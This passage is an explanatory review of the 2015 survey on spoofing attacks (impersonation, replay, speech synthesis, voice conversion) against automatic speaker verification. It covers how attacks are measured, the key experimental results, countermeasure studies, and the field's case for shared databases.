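# The 2015 survey "Spoofing and countermeasures for speaker verification"

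## What the survey covers and how it measures an attack

Automatic speaker verification (ASV) is software that decides from a voice sample whether a speaker is the person they claim to be. Banks use it to check callers by telephone, where the voice may be the only biometric available. A spoofing attack is speech that someone presents to such a system to pass as another person, such as an imitation, a recording or synthesised speech. Standards documents call this a presentation attack. A countermeasure is a detector meant to distinguish genuine speech from spoofed speech, usually a separate program that works alongside the verifier.

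*Spoofing and countermeasures for speaker verification* (2015) is a survey by Zhizheng Wu, Nicholas Evans, Tomi Kinnunen, Junichi Yamagishi, Federico Alegre and Haizhou Li. It appeared online in October 2014 and in print in the journal *Speech Communication* in February 2015. Wu and colleagues review earlier studies of four kinds of spoofing attack, then more recent work on detecting them. They close by criticizing the field for having no standard datasets and for countermeasures that overfitted to the specific attacks their developers already knew about.

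The complaint about datasets predates the survey. In May 2013 Evans, Yamagishi and Kinnunen published a newsletter article with the subtitle "a need for standard corpora, protocols and metrics". They also organised a special session at Interspeech 2013, a speech research conference, and wrote an overview paper for it, *Spoofing and countermeasures for automatic speaker verification*. In it they said they wanted researchers to start collecting shared data and agreeing on metrics, and wanted specialists in speech synthesis and voice conversion to take part, since an attacker would be using those specialists' tools. Wu, Alegre and Phillip De Leon of New Mexico State University joined them for a 2014 handbook chapter, *Speaker Recognition Anti-spoofing*, and Li joined for the survey. The overview and the chapter already contain the survey's four attack classes and most of its approach to measurement.

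### How a verification system reaches a decision

A customer first enrols by giving the system some speech, which it uses to build a model of their voice. When someone later calls and claims to be that customer, the system compares the new speech with the stored model and computes a score, which is higher when the two are more similar. The system accepts the claim if the score is above a preset threshold and rejects it otherwise.

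Before the comparison, software cuts the speech into frames of 20 to 30 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers describing its spectrum, or how its energy is spread over low and high frequencies. Two kinds of speaker model dominated when the survey appeared. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) describes the long-run distribution of a speaker's frames as a weighted sum of bell curves. An i-vector compresses a whole utterance into a list of numbers, typically 200 to 600, which a separate classifier then compares with the customer's i-vector.

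With GMMs, developers usually trained a background model on many people's speech and adapted it to each customer. The score then measures how much better the customer's model explains the new speech than the background model does. For frames $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it is, up to scaling,

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p(x_t \mid \text{customer}) - \log p(x_t \mid \text{background})\big].$$

Shuffling the frames into random order doesn't change this sum, so the score stays the same even though a listener would hear gibberish. An attacker therefore doesn't need to reproduce how the target moves from one sound to the next, because a convincing mix of individual frames is enough. In the 2014 chapter, Evans and colleagues point out that neither kind of model uses the order of events in time, which might otherwise have given some protection.

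They also expected trouble because speech synthesisers and voice converters often describe speech with the same kinds of spectral numbers that verifiers use, so an attacker's software may be working on almost exactly the quantities the verifier measures. Verifiers also compensate for differences between microphones and telephone lines, and this might remove the oddities of a synthetic voice as if they came from a bad line. This worry was speculative, and the chapter cites evidence that systems with such compensation resisted voice conversion somewhat better.

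A text-dependent speaker verification system requires a known phrase, either fixed or randomly prompted, while a text-independent system accepts any speech. Text-dependent systems generally do better with short utterances, which suits cooperative users such as customers accessing an account. Text-independent systems suit surveillance, where speakers don't read out a prompt, though some call centres also use them for authentication.

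Almost all spoofing research before 2014 used text-independent data. Evans and colleagues consider this a weakness of the literature, including their own review, because spoofing threatens authentication, for which text-dependent systems are usually the better choice. They attribute the mismatch mostly to a lack of suitable text-dependent datasets. An error rate from this literature is therefore only indirect evidence about a bank system that asks callers for a passphrase.

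### Four attacks, two points of entry

The survey sorts attacks by how the attacker comes by the speech.

| Attack | What happens | What the attacker needs | Where the speech enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | A person imitates the target's voice without technical aids | Skill at mimicry and familiarity with how the target talks | Microphone |
| Replay | The attacker plays back recorded speech of the target | A recording and a playback device | Usually the microphone |
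| Speech synthesis | Software generates speech in the target's voice from text | Samples of the target's speech, a synthesiser and the expertise to adapt it | Microphone or transmission |
| Voice conversion | Software transforms one person's speech so that it sounds like the target | Someone else's speech to convert, samples of the target and a trained converter | Microphone or transmission |

Replay covers more than the table suggests, because Evans and colleagues include recordings that an attacker has cut up and spliced together. An attacker with enough recorded digits could assemble an account number that the target never read out. Replay also requires the least knowledge of any of the attacks. The usual defence is to prompt the speaker with a random phrase, since the attacker is unlikely to have a recording of those words. This is much less effective against a synthesiser, which can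 produce the prompted phrase.

How much of the target's speech a synthesiser needs depends on its design. Unit selection, used in many commercial products of the period, joins short pieces of recorded speech and generally requires a large, carefully transcribed collection from the target. The synthesisers that raised concern in the survey used statistical models instead. These adapt a model of other speakers using relatively little speech from the target, then pass the resulting acoustic parameters to a vocoder, which turns them into a waveform. One popular method of voice conversion learns from pairs of recordings in which the source speaker and the target say the same sentences, which an attacker may have trouble getting a victim to record. The paper that introduced the *ASVspoof 2019* database still described synthesis and conversion as attacks that usually require specific know-how.

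All four classes of attack aim to fool a machine. Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*, a guide for non-specialists that three of the survey's authors helped to write, point out that people and machines do not hear in the same way. Impersonators mostly copy rhythm, intonation and style, which listeners notice but spectral models largely ignore. Conversely, the 2013 overview describes "artificial signals", short stretches of converted speech that get very high scores from a verifier but are not intelligible as speech. The overview classes them as voice conversion, though they fit that category a little awkwardly.

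The table's last column distinguishes attacks at the microphone, where the attacker talks or holds up a loudspeaker, from attacks on the transmission line between the microphone and the verification software, where the attacker feeds in a signal electronically. With most biometrics, the operator owns the sensor and can watch it, but in telephone banking the caller owns the microphone and uses it unobserved. Where the attack enters also affects detection, because a loudspeaker adds distortions that are absent from a signal fed straight into the line.

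The survey's four classes don't include attacks further inside the system. Someone with access to the software could alter the extracted features, swap a customer's stored model or overwrite the score. Such a break-in is an ordinary computer security problem, and the attacker might not need any speech.

The survey also leaves out disguise, in which a speaker tries not to be recognised. A person on a surveillance watchlist might raise the pitch of their voice so that the system misses a true match, whereas a spoofer tries to make it accept a false one. Li, Cheng and Zheng (2022) later proposed a taxonomy that starts from the application (access control, surveillance or forensics) and treats disguise, alongside spoofing, as a second major form of fakery. The omission is reasonable for a survey about verification, since a bank customer who disguises their voice would only be denied access to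 their own account. But it means the survey's conclusions don't carry over to police or intelligence uses of the same technology.

### Counting errors, then swapping the impostors

A verification system can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of attempts by impostors or attackers that the system accepts. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. Both depend on the threshold. Raising it makes the system more secure but less convenient, because fewer impostors are accepted and more genuine users are rejected.

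Researchers like to report a single number, usually the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. A lower EER is better. Bonastre and colleagues concede that ISO standards have deprecated the EER, and they defend it only as a compact summary of how well a system separates genuine speakers from impostors. A real operator would rarely choose the equal-error threshold. A bank guarding large transfers, for example, would presumably accept more false rejections in order to have fewer false acceptances.

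An ordinary evaluation uses zero-effort impostors, people who claim another identity but speak in their own normal voice. In practice, a researcher scores a recording of one speaker against the model of another. *Spoofing and anti-spoofing*, a set of tutorial slides by four of the survey's authors, describes this as potentially unrealistic and as a test of usability and convenience more than security.

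The generic spoofing test adapts this procedure. The researcher first scores a set of genuine trials and a set of zero-effort impostor trials to get the baseline error rates, then replaces the impostor trials with spoofed trials and scores those with the same system. The genuine trials stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the attack.

Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 genuine trials and 1,000 zero-effort impostor trials, and at some threshold it wrongly rejects 20 of the genuine trials and wrongly accepts 20 of the impostor trials. Both error rates are 2%, so the EER is 2%. If 1,000 spoofed trials then replace the impostor trials and 300 of them pass at the same threshold, the FAR under attack is 30%. The FRR is still 2%, so customers would notice no change.

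Some studies instead recompute the EER on the genuine and spoofed trials together, moving the threshold until the two error rates are equal again. In the invented example, that might happen at a stricter setting where the system accepts 120 spoofed trials and rejects 120 genuine ones, for an EER of 12%. The same attack on the same system could therefore appear as 30% in one article and 12% in another. The fixed-threshold figure is closer to what an operator would experience, since nobody resets a threshold in response to an attack they haven't noticed. The recomputed EER measures how well any threshold could separate customers from attackers. It can even exceed 50%, which means that spoofed speech typically scores higher than the real customer's.

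The test also applies to countermeasures. The 2013 overview describes a draft standard from TABULA RASA, a European Union project on spoofing, that compares four conditions: zero-effort impostors with the countermeasure off and on, and spoofed trials with the countermeasure off and on. Both comparisons matter because a detector that flagged every caller as fake would stop every attack but also reject every genuine caller. In the invented example, suppose a countermeasure catches 270 of the 300 spoofed trials that got through, but also flags 50 of the 1,000 genuine callers. The FAR under attack falls from 30% to 3%, and the FRR rises from 2% to between 5% and 7%, depending on how many of those 50 callers the verifier would have rejected anyway.

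Replacing every impostor with an attacker is an extreme assumption. Bonastre and colleagues give a case in which the most effective synthetic and converted speech raised a verifier's EER from 2.5% to over 50%, but they warn against reading such a figure as a forecast, since it may be too pessimistic unless one considers how often attacks occur. If only one impostor in a hundred in the invented example used spoofed speech, the overall FAR without a countermeasure would be 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 2.3%, compared with a baseline of 2%. A customer whose voice the attacker had copied would still face a 30% chance of a break-in on each attempt.

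## Experiments that attacked speaker verification

The attack studies reviewed in the survey range from tests with two speakers to simulations with hundreds. Nearly all follow the substitution procedure described above, but they use different verifiers, databases and error measures. Figures such as 70% for one attack and 17% for another therefore can't be compared directly.

### Human mimics and recordings

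Lau, Wagner and Tran tested mimicry in the mid-2000s with YOHO, a database of 138 speakers. They used a verifier to find the people in the database who sounded most like each impersonator. Evans and colleagues report in their 2014 chapter that the impersonators could readily adapt their voices to get past the system, but only when the target's voice was already similar. In further work, mimicry raised the false acceptance rate from close to 0% to between 10% and 60%. Linguistic expertise helped only when the two voices were very different.

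Choosing targets whose voices already resemble the mimic's gives the mimic a large advantage. A fraudster presumably chooses victims by how much money they have, and can't easily run thousands of customers' voices through a verifier to find a good match. In 2005, Mariéthoz and Bengio got a contrary result with professional imitators, who imitated better than ordinary people did but still failed to fool the system.

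Phonetic studies don't settle the disagreement. Imitators are good at copying speaking rate and long-term intonation, but the findings on formants (the resonances of the vocal tract, which shape the spectrum a verifier measures) conflict. One study found that an imitator couldn't shift his formants towards the target's, and another found the opposite. The targets are often celebrities, and researchers struggle to get recordings of them that are technically comparable with the mimic's, so a low score might reflect a different microphone as much as a poor imitation. Evans and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too limited to say whether impersonation is a real threat.

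Replay experiments produced larger effects with equally small samples. In 1999 Lindberg and Blomberg joined recorded digits and played them to a text-dependent system. The FAR rose from 1% to 89% for male speech and from 5% to 100% for female speech. However, Alegre, Janicki and Evans, in *Re-assessing the threat of replay spoofing attacks against automatic speaker verification*, point out that the experiment had only two speakers, so each pair of figures describes one person.

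Villalba and Lleida later recorded five speakers, sometimes with a distant microphone, and replayed the recordings over analogue and digital telephone channels. The error rate rose from 1% to almost 70%. Evans and colleagues call this an EER, while Alegre and colleagues call it the FAR at the original threshold. The second reading is more plausible, because an EER of 70% would mean that distant recordings of customers usually scored higher than the customers themselves. In another experiment, the system accepted 93% of replayed recordings, but the researchers didn't report the baseline error rate, so it is hard to know how much of that was due to the attack.

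These samples are far too small to estimate how often replay would succeed against customers in general. They do show that replay can work very well, and the increases are so large that chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

### Synthetic and converted voices

Software made larger studies possible, since a researcher can generate thousands of spoofed trials from an existing database without recruiting anyone. Masuko and colleagues published the first attack with statistical speech synthesis in 1999, using 20 speakers. Their verifier, which prompted users for a phrase, accepted no human impostors and rejected about 7% of genuine attempts. When the team adapted a synthesiser to each speaker, the verifier accepted over 70% of the synthetic speech.

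The same team later added pitch to the verifier and improved the synthesiser's pitch. Acceptance of synthetic speech fell to 32%, but the FAR for human impostors rose to 1.8%. In 2010, De Leon, Pucher and Yamagishi revisited the problem in *Evaluation of the Vulnerability of Speaker Verification to Synthetic Speech* because speech synthesis and speaker verification had both improved so much since then.

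In one experiment, researchers took 284 speakers from the Wall Street Journal corpus, which contains recordings of people reading newspaper text aloud, and dropped one because of a recording problem. They built a synthetic voice for each of the other 283 and tested whether a GMM verifier would accept it as the person it was modelled on. The verifier, which had an EER of 0.4% on human speech, accepted 254 of the 283 synthetic voices, or 90%.

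The team repeated the experiment twice with the same speakers. *Detection of synthetic speech for the problem of imposture* (De Leon, Hernaez and colleagues, 2011) added a verifier based on a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between the customer's speech and everyone else's. The GMM system accepted 259 synthetic voices (91.5%) and the SVM accepted 271 (95.8%). *Evaluation of Speaker Verification Security and Detection of HMM-based Synthetic Speech* (De Leon, Pucher and colleagues, 2012) reported that the GMM system accepted 85.5% of synthetic voices and the SVM 81.3%.

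This explains why reviews give different figures for what looks like one experiment. The 91% in the 2013 overview by Evans and colleagues matches the 2011 result, and the 86% and 81% in the 2014 chapter are the 2012 results, rounded. The 2012 figures are better to cite because they come from the fuller evaluation. With 283 trials, the standard error of each percentage is only about two points, but the SVM's acceptance rate fell by more than 14 points between the two results, and the SVM went from being the more vulnerable system to the less vulnerable one. The speakers hadn't changed, so the difference must come mostly from how the team set up the software. Even a fairly large experiment therefore gives a success rate for a particular configuration, and the second digit of that rate isn't reliable.

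Conditions also favoured the attacker. The recordings were clean, and the synthesiser and verifier were trained on different parts of the same corpus, so no differences in microphone or background noise could expose the synthetic voices. Each target's voice was copied from between 73 seconds and 27 minutes of speech. De Leon and colleagues acknowledge that for some speakers this was more than an attacker could practically collect. However, Evans and colleagues mention similar findings with BATVOX, a forensic speaker verification tool, so the weakness wasn't confined to systems researchers had built for themselves.

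Voice conversion studies started from higher baseline error rates. An early one raised a verifier's EER from 16% to 26%. Another raised it from 10% to over 60%, and the converted speech had no audible signs of manipulation. Artificial signals, the unintelligible snippets mentioned earlier, raised the EER even more after researchers optimised them automatically, from 10% to almost 80% on a GMM system and from 5% to almost 65% on a more advanced one.

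The most cited conversion result comes from 2012, when Kinnunen, Wu, Li and others attacked five verifiers using telephone speech and a basic conversion method. All five were vulnerable, and the FAR of the most robust rose from 3% to over 17%. The synthesis experiments used clean speech, so the gap between this 17% and their 81% doesn't show that conversion is the weaker attack.

A fairer comparison would test both attacks on the same speakers and systems. Wu, De Leon and colleagues (2016) published one after the survey appeared, in *Anti-Spoofing for Text-Independent Speaker Verification*. They built five speech synthesisers and eight voice converters from recordings of 106 speakers of British English. Each spoofed trial used the same sentence as the impostor trial it replaced. They ran over a million spoofed trials against three types of verifier, each with either 5 or 50 sentences of enrolment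 speech.

They fixed the thresholds beforehand using human speech only. On average, synthesis produced FARs of over 95% for male voices and over 80% for female voices, and the more sophisticated converters came close to 80% for both. The highest FAR was 99.95%. Even the crudest converter, which changed only the overall tilt of the spectrum, raised the FAR of nearly every system. The recordings were again near-ideal, so the FARs would probably be lower over a telephone line. Still, synthesis and conversion now looked similarly dangerous.

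More enrolment speech didn't reliably protect the systems against spoofing. It generally made them better at rejecting ordinary impostors, but under one conversion attack on male voices, the false acceptance rate of an i-vector system rose from 97.4% with 5 enrolment sentences to 99.5% with 50. If anything, a more detailed model of the enrolled speaker seems to have been easier for a good copy to match.

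### Why systems accepted speech that people could hear was fake

The synthetic voices in these studies often didn't fool people. In informal tests in 2011, De Leon and colleagues found that listeners could easily and consistently pick them out. Listeners also easily detected the converted speech in the five-system experiment. Evans and colleagues write that verifiers were essentially "deaf" to obvious artefacts.

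A verifier's score only shows whether the customer's model or the background model fits the frames better. Both models describe human speech, so the score can't show that a voice is artificial. If a synthesiser gets the target's spectral envelope roughly right, the customer's model fits better, and a buzzing quality or unnaturally smooth transitions between sounds may not lower the score much. A listener follows the speech over time and hears those faults at once. Li, one of the survey's authors, makes the same contrast in the slides *Voice Conversion and Anti-spoofing of Speaker Verification*, which say that machines process speech frame by frame, while people listen across both time and frequency.

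De Leon and colleagues found that the scores of synthetic voices overlapped heavily with those of real customers. This rules out the simplest remedy, a stricter threshold, because a threshold high enough to reject most synthetic voices would also reject many customers.

Ignoring time can't fully explain the vulnerability, because Masuko's verifier modelled time and still accepted over 70% of the synthetic speech. It used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a sequence of sounds, and checked the speech against the phonemes of the prompted phrase. The synthesiser used the same family of models, so it could produce the right sounds in the right order as well as the right spectra. Modelling time protects a verifier only if the verifier measures something the attacker's software gets wrong.

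Li also uses the slogan "More robust = more vulnerable", which matches the earlier worry that verifiers that compensate for bad lines may be easier to fool. The enrolment result above fits the slogan, but the most resistant verifier in the five-system conversion experiment used such compensation.

### Rating the four attacks

The ratings below are an attempt to summarize this uneven literature by rating each attack on accessibility and effectiveness. Accessibility means whether ordinary people could carry out the attack or only technical experts could. Effectiveness means how much the attack raises false acceptances, rated separately for text-independent and text-dependent systems. The ratings appear in the 2014 chapter and, slightly shortened, in Li's slides, which credit them to the survey.

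| Attack | Accessibility | Effectiveness, text-independent | Effectiveness, text-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Low | Low or unknown | Low or unknown |
| Replay | High | High according to Evans and colleagues, low according to Li | Low with random phrases, high with a fixed phrase |
| Speech synthesis | Medium, expected to become high | High | High |
| Voice conversion | Medium, expected to become high | High | High |

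The two versions conflict on replay against text-independent systems, and "high" is almost certainly right. An attacker can use any good recording of the customer against such a system, so replay should work at least as well there as against a system that asks for a fixed phrase. The chapter's prose also calls replay highly effective against text-independent systems. A 2016 study by Wu and colleagues, which shares two authors with the survey, lists replay among the three highest-risk attacks. The "low" may be a mistake in the slides, or it may reflect an expectation that replay was the weaker attack, which some of the same researchers held until they tested it.

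The other ratings are not equally well supported. "Low or unknown" is fair for impersonation, though "unknown" is the more accurate word. The "high" rating for synthesis and conversion against text-independent systems has the best support, since several teams found large effects on different data. The same rating for text-dependent systems has much less support. The main direct evidence is Masuko's work with 20 speakers, together with the fact that a synthesiser can produce a prompted phrase.

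Evans and colleagues also warn, in the chapter's conclusion, that some of the attacks are expensive and too technically demanding for unskilled attackers, and that studies of them arguably overestimate the level of vulnerability. They wanted a proper risk assessment so that evaluations wouldn't be "overly-alarmist". This seems right to me as far as it goes, because an acceptance rate of 81% measures how often a good copy of a customer's voice is accepted, and a bank also needs to know how many people can make such a copy.

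### The 2014 reassessment of replay

By that standard, replay should have worried researchers most, because it is the easiest attack to carry out. Yet they had tested it on only a handful of speakers, while they had tested speech synthesis and voice conversion on large databases. In 2014, Alegre, Janicki and Evans set out to compare all three on equal terms. They expected replay to be the least effective because they assumed that attacks requiring more effort work better. They found no experiments in the literature that confirmed this, so in their initial comparison they rated the other two "high" and gave replay a question mark.

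They simulated the replay. A recording passes through the attacker's microphone, the room where the victim spoke, the attacker's loudspeaker and the room where the attack happens, and each of these alters the sound. One can represent each by an impulse response, its reaction to a single sharp click, and combine them by convolution. The team assumed that the attacker already had a high-quality recording $x(t)$, so that only the last two mattered:

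$$y(t) = x(t) * \mathrm{spk}(t) * b(t),$$

where $\mathrm{spk}$ is the response of a popular smartphone's loudspeaker, $b$ is that of an office, and $*$ denotes convolution. They applied this to male speakers from a standard telephone database and tested six verifiers.

The table gives results for three of them after score normalisation, a routine adjustment that makes scores comparable across speakers. Each attack column shows the recomputed EER, followed by the FAR at the original threshold.

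| Verifier | EER, zero-effort impostors | Replay | Voice conversion | Speech synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 8.6% | 32.6% / 58.9% | 33.7% / 91.4% | 27.3% / 71.8% |
| SVM with factor analysis | 5.7% | 24.3% / 60.5% | 24.0% / 73.2% | 11.9% / 56.5% |
| i-vector | 3.0% | 30.7% / 80.9% | 19.3% / 84.7% | 10.8% / 30.0% |

Alegre and colleagues conclude that replay is more effective than voice conversion and speech synthesis, which both take more work. The difference in EER is clearest for the i-vector system, the most accurate of the six against ordinary impostors. Its EER was 31% under replay, 19% under conversion and 11% under synthesis. Replay was also more effective than synthesis against all six systems after normalisation. It was more effective than conversion against only three of the six, and two of those differences were small.

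The fixed-threshold figures weaken the conclusion further. With the threshold unchanged, all three systems in the table accepted converted speech more often than replayed speech. The two measures differ because many converted voices scored only a little above the old threshold, so raising it would reject them. Replayed recordings scored more like the real customer, which makes them harder to stop this way.

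The attackers' advantages weren't equal either. The voice conversion attack used exact knowledge of how the verifier processed speech, the replay attack used a near-perfect recording, and the speech synthesis attack used default settings and three utterances from each target. An impulse response also leaves out background noise and any distortion from a loudspeaker played too loud. I therefore wouldn't put much weight on the ranking. Still, an attack requiring no expertise let a simulated intruder into the best verifier about 81% of the time, which is enough to reject the assumption that such an easy attack must be weak. The team recommended considering how easy an attack is as well as how often it succeeds.

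### Did cloning become easy?

In 2014 Evans and colleagues wrote that nobody sold voice conversion systems, and that commercial text-to-speech products came with ready-made voices that users couldn't adapt to a particular person. They considered it "only a matter of time" before anyone could get synthesis and conversion software that adapts to a chosen voice.

Access improved quickly. By 2016, Wu and colleagues described state-of-the-art open-source software for synthesis and conversion as readily available, and called the two attacks perhaps the most accessible and effective ways to spoof a verifier. The chapter, which Wu and Yamagishi also worked on, had rated their accessibility only "medium". Wu and colleagues also noted that these attacks, unlike replay, can keep up a live conversation with a call centre. Their conversion attack that reached 99.5% against the i-vector system used an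 open-source toolkit with nearly all its default settings, trained on 24 short sentences per speaker. Running it still took some technical skill, so accessibility was not quite "high" in the sense of available to the masses.

The verifiers have changed since then too. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), current systems use deep neural networks to extract speaker embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a voice, and perform significantly better in real-world conditions. They are used in banking, unlocking phones and controlling access in law enforcement. But better performance with ordinary speakers doesn't establish resistance to cloned voices, as the enrolment experiment in 2016 showed. Because both the voice-copying software and the verifiers have changed, the old success rates could be too high or too low for current systems.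 The 2014 prediction about access was well on its way to coming true within two years, but finding the chance that a current clone passes a current verifier requires testing the two together.

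## Experiments on detecting spoofed speech, and the case for common standards

A good copy of a customer's voice can score as highly as the customer's real voice, so countermeasures look for traces that spoofing leaves in the speech. Replay adds the effects of an extra microphone and a loudspeaker, while speech synthesis and voice conversion leave signal-processing errors.

Impersonation leaves no such traces, because the mimic is a live person speaking into the same kind of microphone a customer would use. In 2014 Evans and colleagues knew of no work on detecting it, and they expected a detector to be hard to design if the threat proved real. A more accurate verifier is probably a better defence than a detector.

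### Detecting replay

Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* that people never repeat an utterance identically. If an attempt matches an earlier one too closely, it is probably a recording. A text-dependent system can therefore store past attempts and compare each new one with them. One design stores only the five strongest spectral peaks in each frame of voiced sound, and flags an attempt whose peaks match a stored set too closely.

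In a long series of telephone experiments, this kind of comparison usually lowered the EER. *Playback attack detection for text-dependent speaker verification over telephone channels* describes a version adapted from software that recognises songs, with an average EER of 1.0% over three types of attack. But the method only works if the system has already received the utterance that the attacker plays back. If the attacker recorded the customer saying the passphrase somewhere else, the system has nothing to match the recording with the first time it is played.

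Other detectors check for the effects of the equipment and the room. Villalba and Lleida, who used distant microphones in their replay attack, also built a detector for it, with an error rate below 10%. *A Study on Replay Attack and Anti-Spoofing for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2017) explains that distance adds noise and reverberation, which flatten the spectrum and reduce the signal's modulation. According to the tutorial slides *Spoofing attacks in automatic speaker verification* (2018), the detector cut the FAR under attack from 68% to between 0% and 17%, depending on the condition. The slides put the EER under attack at only about 20%, which supports reading the "almost 70%" in earlier reviews as a FAR. However, an attacker who recorded the victim from close up would avoid most of the effects the detector measured.

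A third experiment, with 13 speakers, compared two detectors of channel effects. Under replay attack, the unprotected verifier had an EER of 40%, which fell to 29% with one detector and 10% with the other. The better result fits the method in *Playback Attack Detection Based on Channel Pattern Noise* by Wang, He and colleagues (2011). They summarised the noise that recording equipment leaves in a signal with a few coefficients and statistics, then trained an SVM to recognise playback. They report an improvement of "about 30%", which must mean percentage points. Even an EER of 10% is poor for a bank, since at that threshold the system rejects one in ten genuine customers and accepts one in ten replays.

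### Detecting synthetic and converted speech

Some early detectors measured the faults of particular synthesisers, such as an unnatural range of spectral values over an utterance. Others used phase, which describes how a sound's component waves line up in time. People are fairly insensitive to phase, so vocoders usually simplify it, and a program can measure the difference from natural speech.

Pitch can also help detect synthetic speech, because statistical synthesisers tend to produce pitch that changes too smoothly, and unit selection often produces sudden jumps where two pieces of recorded speech meet. Evans and colleagues nevertheless found no solution that worked regardless of the synthesis method.

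Some voice conversion changes neither phase nor pitch. Alegre, Amehraye and Evans, in *Spoofing countermeasures to protect automatic speaker verification from voice conversion*, tested a method that filters each frame of the attacker's speech $Y(f)$ to give

$$Y'(f) = \frac{|H_x(f)|}{|H_y(f)|}\,Y(f),$$

where $H_x$ and $H_y$ describe the vocal tracts of the target and the attacker. The fraction is a positive real number at every frequency, so it changes the strength of each component and leaves its phase alone. With the FRR held at 10%, this attack raised the FAR of the most resistant of five verifiers from 1% to 54%, and that of the most vulnerable from 6% to 88%.

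The team's countermeasure used a side effect of the conversion. The converter pulls each frame towards a nearby peak in a statistical model of the target's voice. Consecutive frames often move towards the same peak, so they end up closer together than in natural speech. The detector measures these distances and compares their distribution with the one in the target's enrolment speech. Its EER was 2.7%, which later reviews report as "under 3%".

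The experiment was large for the field, with roughly 1,000 genuine and 10,000 converted trials from male telephone speakers. Alegre and colleagues developed the system on one year's recordings and evaluated it on another's, but they relied on a degree of knowledge about the attack that they themselves call "wholly unrealistic". They compared distances in three numerical descriptions of speech and found almost no difference between genuine and converted speech in the verifier's own features. The difference was largest in linear prediction coefficients, which the converter used to build its filter, so they chose those. A developer who had never seen the converter would have had much less reason to consider them.

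### An attempt to detect attacks absent from training

Some of the same researchers then tried a method from image analysis that is popular for face recognition. In *A new speaker verification spoofing countermeasure based on local binary patterns*, Alegre, Vipperla and colleagues treated an utterance as an image. Each column is a frame, and each of the 51 rows holds one spectral or energy value or its rate of change. The program compares every cell with its eight neighbours, writing 1 for each neighbour with a higher value and 0 for the others, which gives one of 256 possible patterns.

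The program keeps only the 58 patterns that switch between 0 and 1 at most twice around the ring of neighbours. It then counts how often each occurs in every row except the first and last, which gives 58 × 49 = 2,842 numbers per utterance. Researchers hoped that spoofing would disturb this texture even when individual frames looked right. The detector compares the counts with those from the customer's enrolment speech.

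The team tuned the method on converted speech, then tested it also on synthetic speech and artificial signals, which are unintelligible snippets that get high scores from verifiers. These are the EERs for the new detector and the earlier one, which was based on distances between frames.

| Attack | Frame distances | Local binary patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion | 2.7% | 8% |
| Speech synthesis | 10% | 0.5% |
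| Artificial signals | 35% | 0% |

The first column shows how narrow the 2.7% result was. Artificial signals come from a modified version of the same conversion algorithm, yet the distance detector reduced the FAR of a GMM verifier under that attack only from 91% to 89%. Local binary patterns reduced the FAR to zero.

Alegre and colleagues acknowledge that they had worked with all three attacks before, so none was truly "unseen", and it would be too generous to call this detection of unknown attacks. The new method was also worse than the old one at detecting converted speech, and they suggested combining the two.

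A follow-up study gives cleaner evidence of overfitting because it changed the classifier but kept the local binary patterns. In *A One-Class Classification Approach to Generalised Speaker Verification Spoofing Countermeasures*, Alegre, Amehraye and Evans trained an SVM on genuine speech and almost 10,000 converted utterances. The SVM had an EER of 0% on converted speech but did poorly on the other two attacks. It had learned a boundary between genuine and converted speech, so other kinds of fake speech could fall on the genuine side.

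Their alternative was a one-class detector, which models only genuine speech and flags anything too unlike it. One such detector cut the FAR of an i-vector verifier from 55% to 4.1% under voice conversion, from 11% to zero under synthesis, and from 4.8% to zero under artificial signals. The team therefore gave up some accuracy on the attack they knew but got much better results on the others. They still used converted speech to choose the detector's settings, so the method relied on some prior knowledge of attacks.

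### Why a shared database was necessary but insufficient

Wu and colleagues criticized how such experiments were generally done. There was no standard collection of spoofed speech, so researchers had to make their own attacks. They then developed detectors for those attacks, usually knowing how the attack worked and often training on its output. A bank can't do this, because it doesn't know which software the next attacker will use. Evans and colleagues had concluded in 2013 that performance estimates obtained this way were "at best optimistic".

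Matched recording conditions made the problem worse. The speech used to build a customer's model and the speech used for the attack often came from similar rooms and telephone lines. Over an unfamiliar line, noise might hide the marks of a vocoder, or distortion might make a genuine customer sound synthetic. Tests under matched conditions can't show how often either happens. The 2013 overview applied this criticism to "some" past work, and the 2014 chapter applied it to "the majority".

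The results also couldn't be compared across teams. Many researchers started from the same telephone recordings, which the US standards institute NIST had published for its speaker recognition evaluations, but each team used its own algorithms to turn them into spoofed speech. Comparing an EER of 2.7% for one team's converted speech with an EER of 10% for a verifier attacked with another team's replays doesn't show which countermeasure is better.

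The two faults need different remedies. Testing everyone's systems on the same files with the same rules makes the results comparable, but they may still be far too optimistic. If the shared database contained speech from a single voice converter, every team could learn that converter's flaws, and the resulting ranking would be fair but of little use for predicting how well the systems detect other attacks. To correct the overestimation, the test data must include attacks that developers haven't seen, recorded under varied conditions.

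Alegre and colleagues therefore wanted different people to create the attacks and the countermeasures. Evans and colleagues asked for databases with many spoofing algorithms and realistic variation between recording sessions. They accepted that known attacks are useful for developing detectors but objected to treating the resulting error rates as estimates of practical performance.

A shared database can also introduce errors, because a single flaw in it can inflate the results of every team that uses it. *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems* (2020) examined the later ASVspoof 2017 replay database and found that detectors could appear successful by exploiting accidental features of the recordings. It proposed discarding the silence and other non-speech sounds before and after each utterance.

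Even hidden test attacks are a little easier to detect than a real adversary's. The converter in the distance experiment was designed with knowledge of the verifier's features, but not to evade the distance detector. An attacker who knew about that detector might be able to make consecutive frames vary more. A fixed database can't include an attacker who adapts to each countermeasure, even if it includes attacks that are new to the developers.

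### Measuring a verifier and a countermeasure together

Testing a detector alone is simple because it only has to separate genuine speech from spoofed speech, but an operator needs to know how the detector and verifier perform together.

Consider an invented system that accepts a caller only if both programs do. The countermeasure rejects 5% of genuine speech and catches 90% of attacks. The verifier alone rejects 2% of genuine customers and accepts 40% of attacks. If the two programs make their errors independently, the combined rates are

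$$\mathrm{FRR} = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.98 = 6.9\%,$$

$$\mathrm{FAR}_{\text{spoof}} = 0.10 \times 0.40 = 4\%.$$

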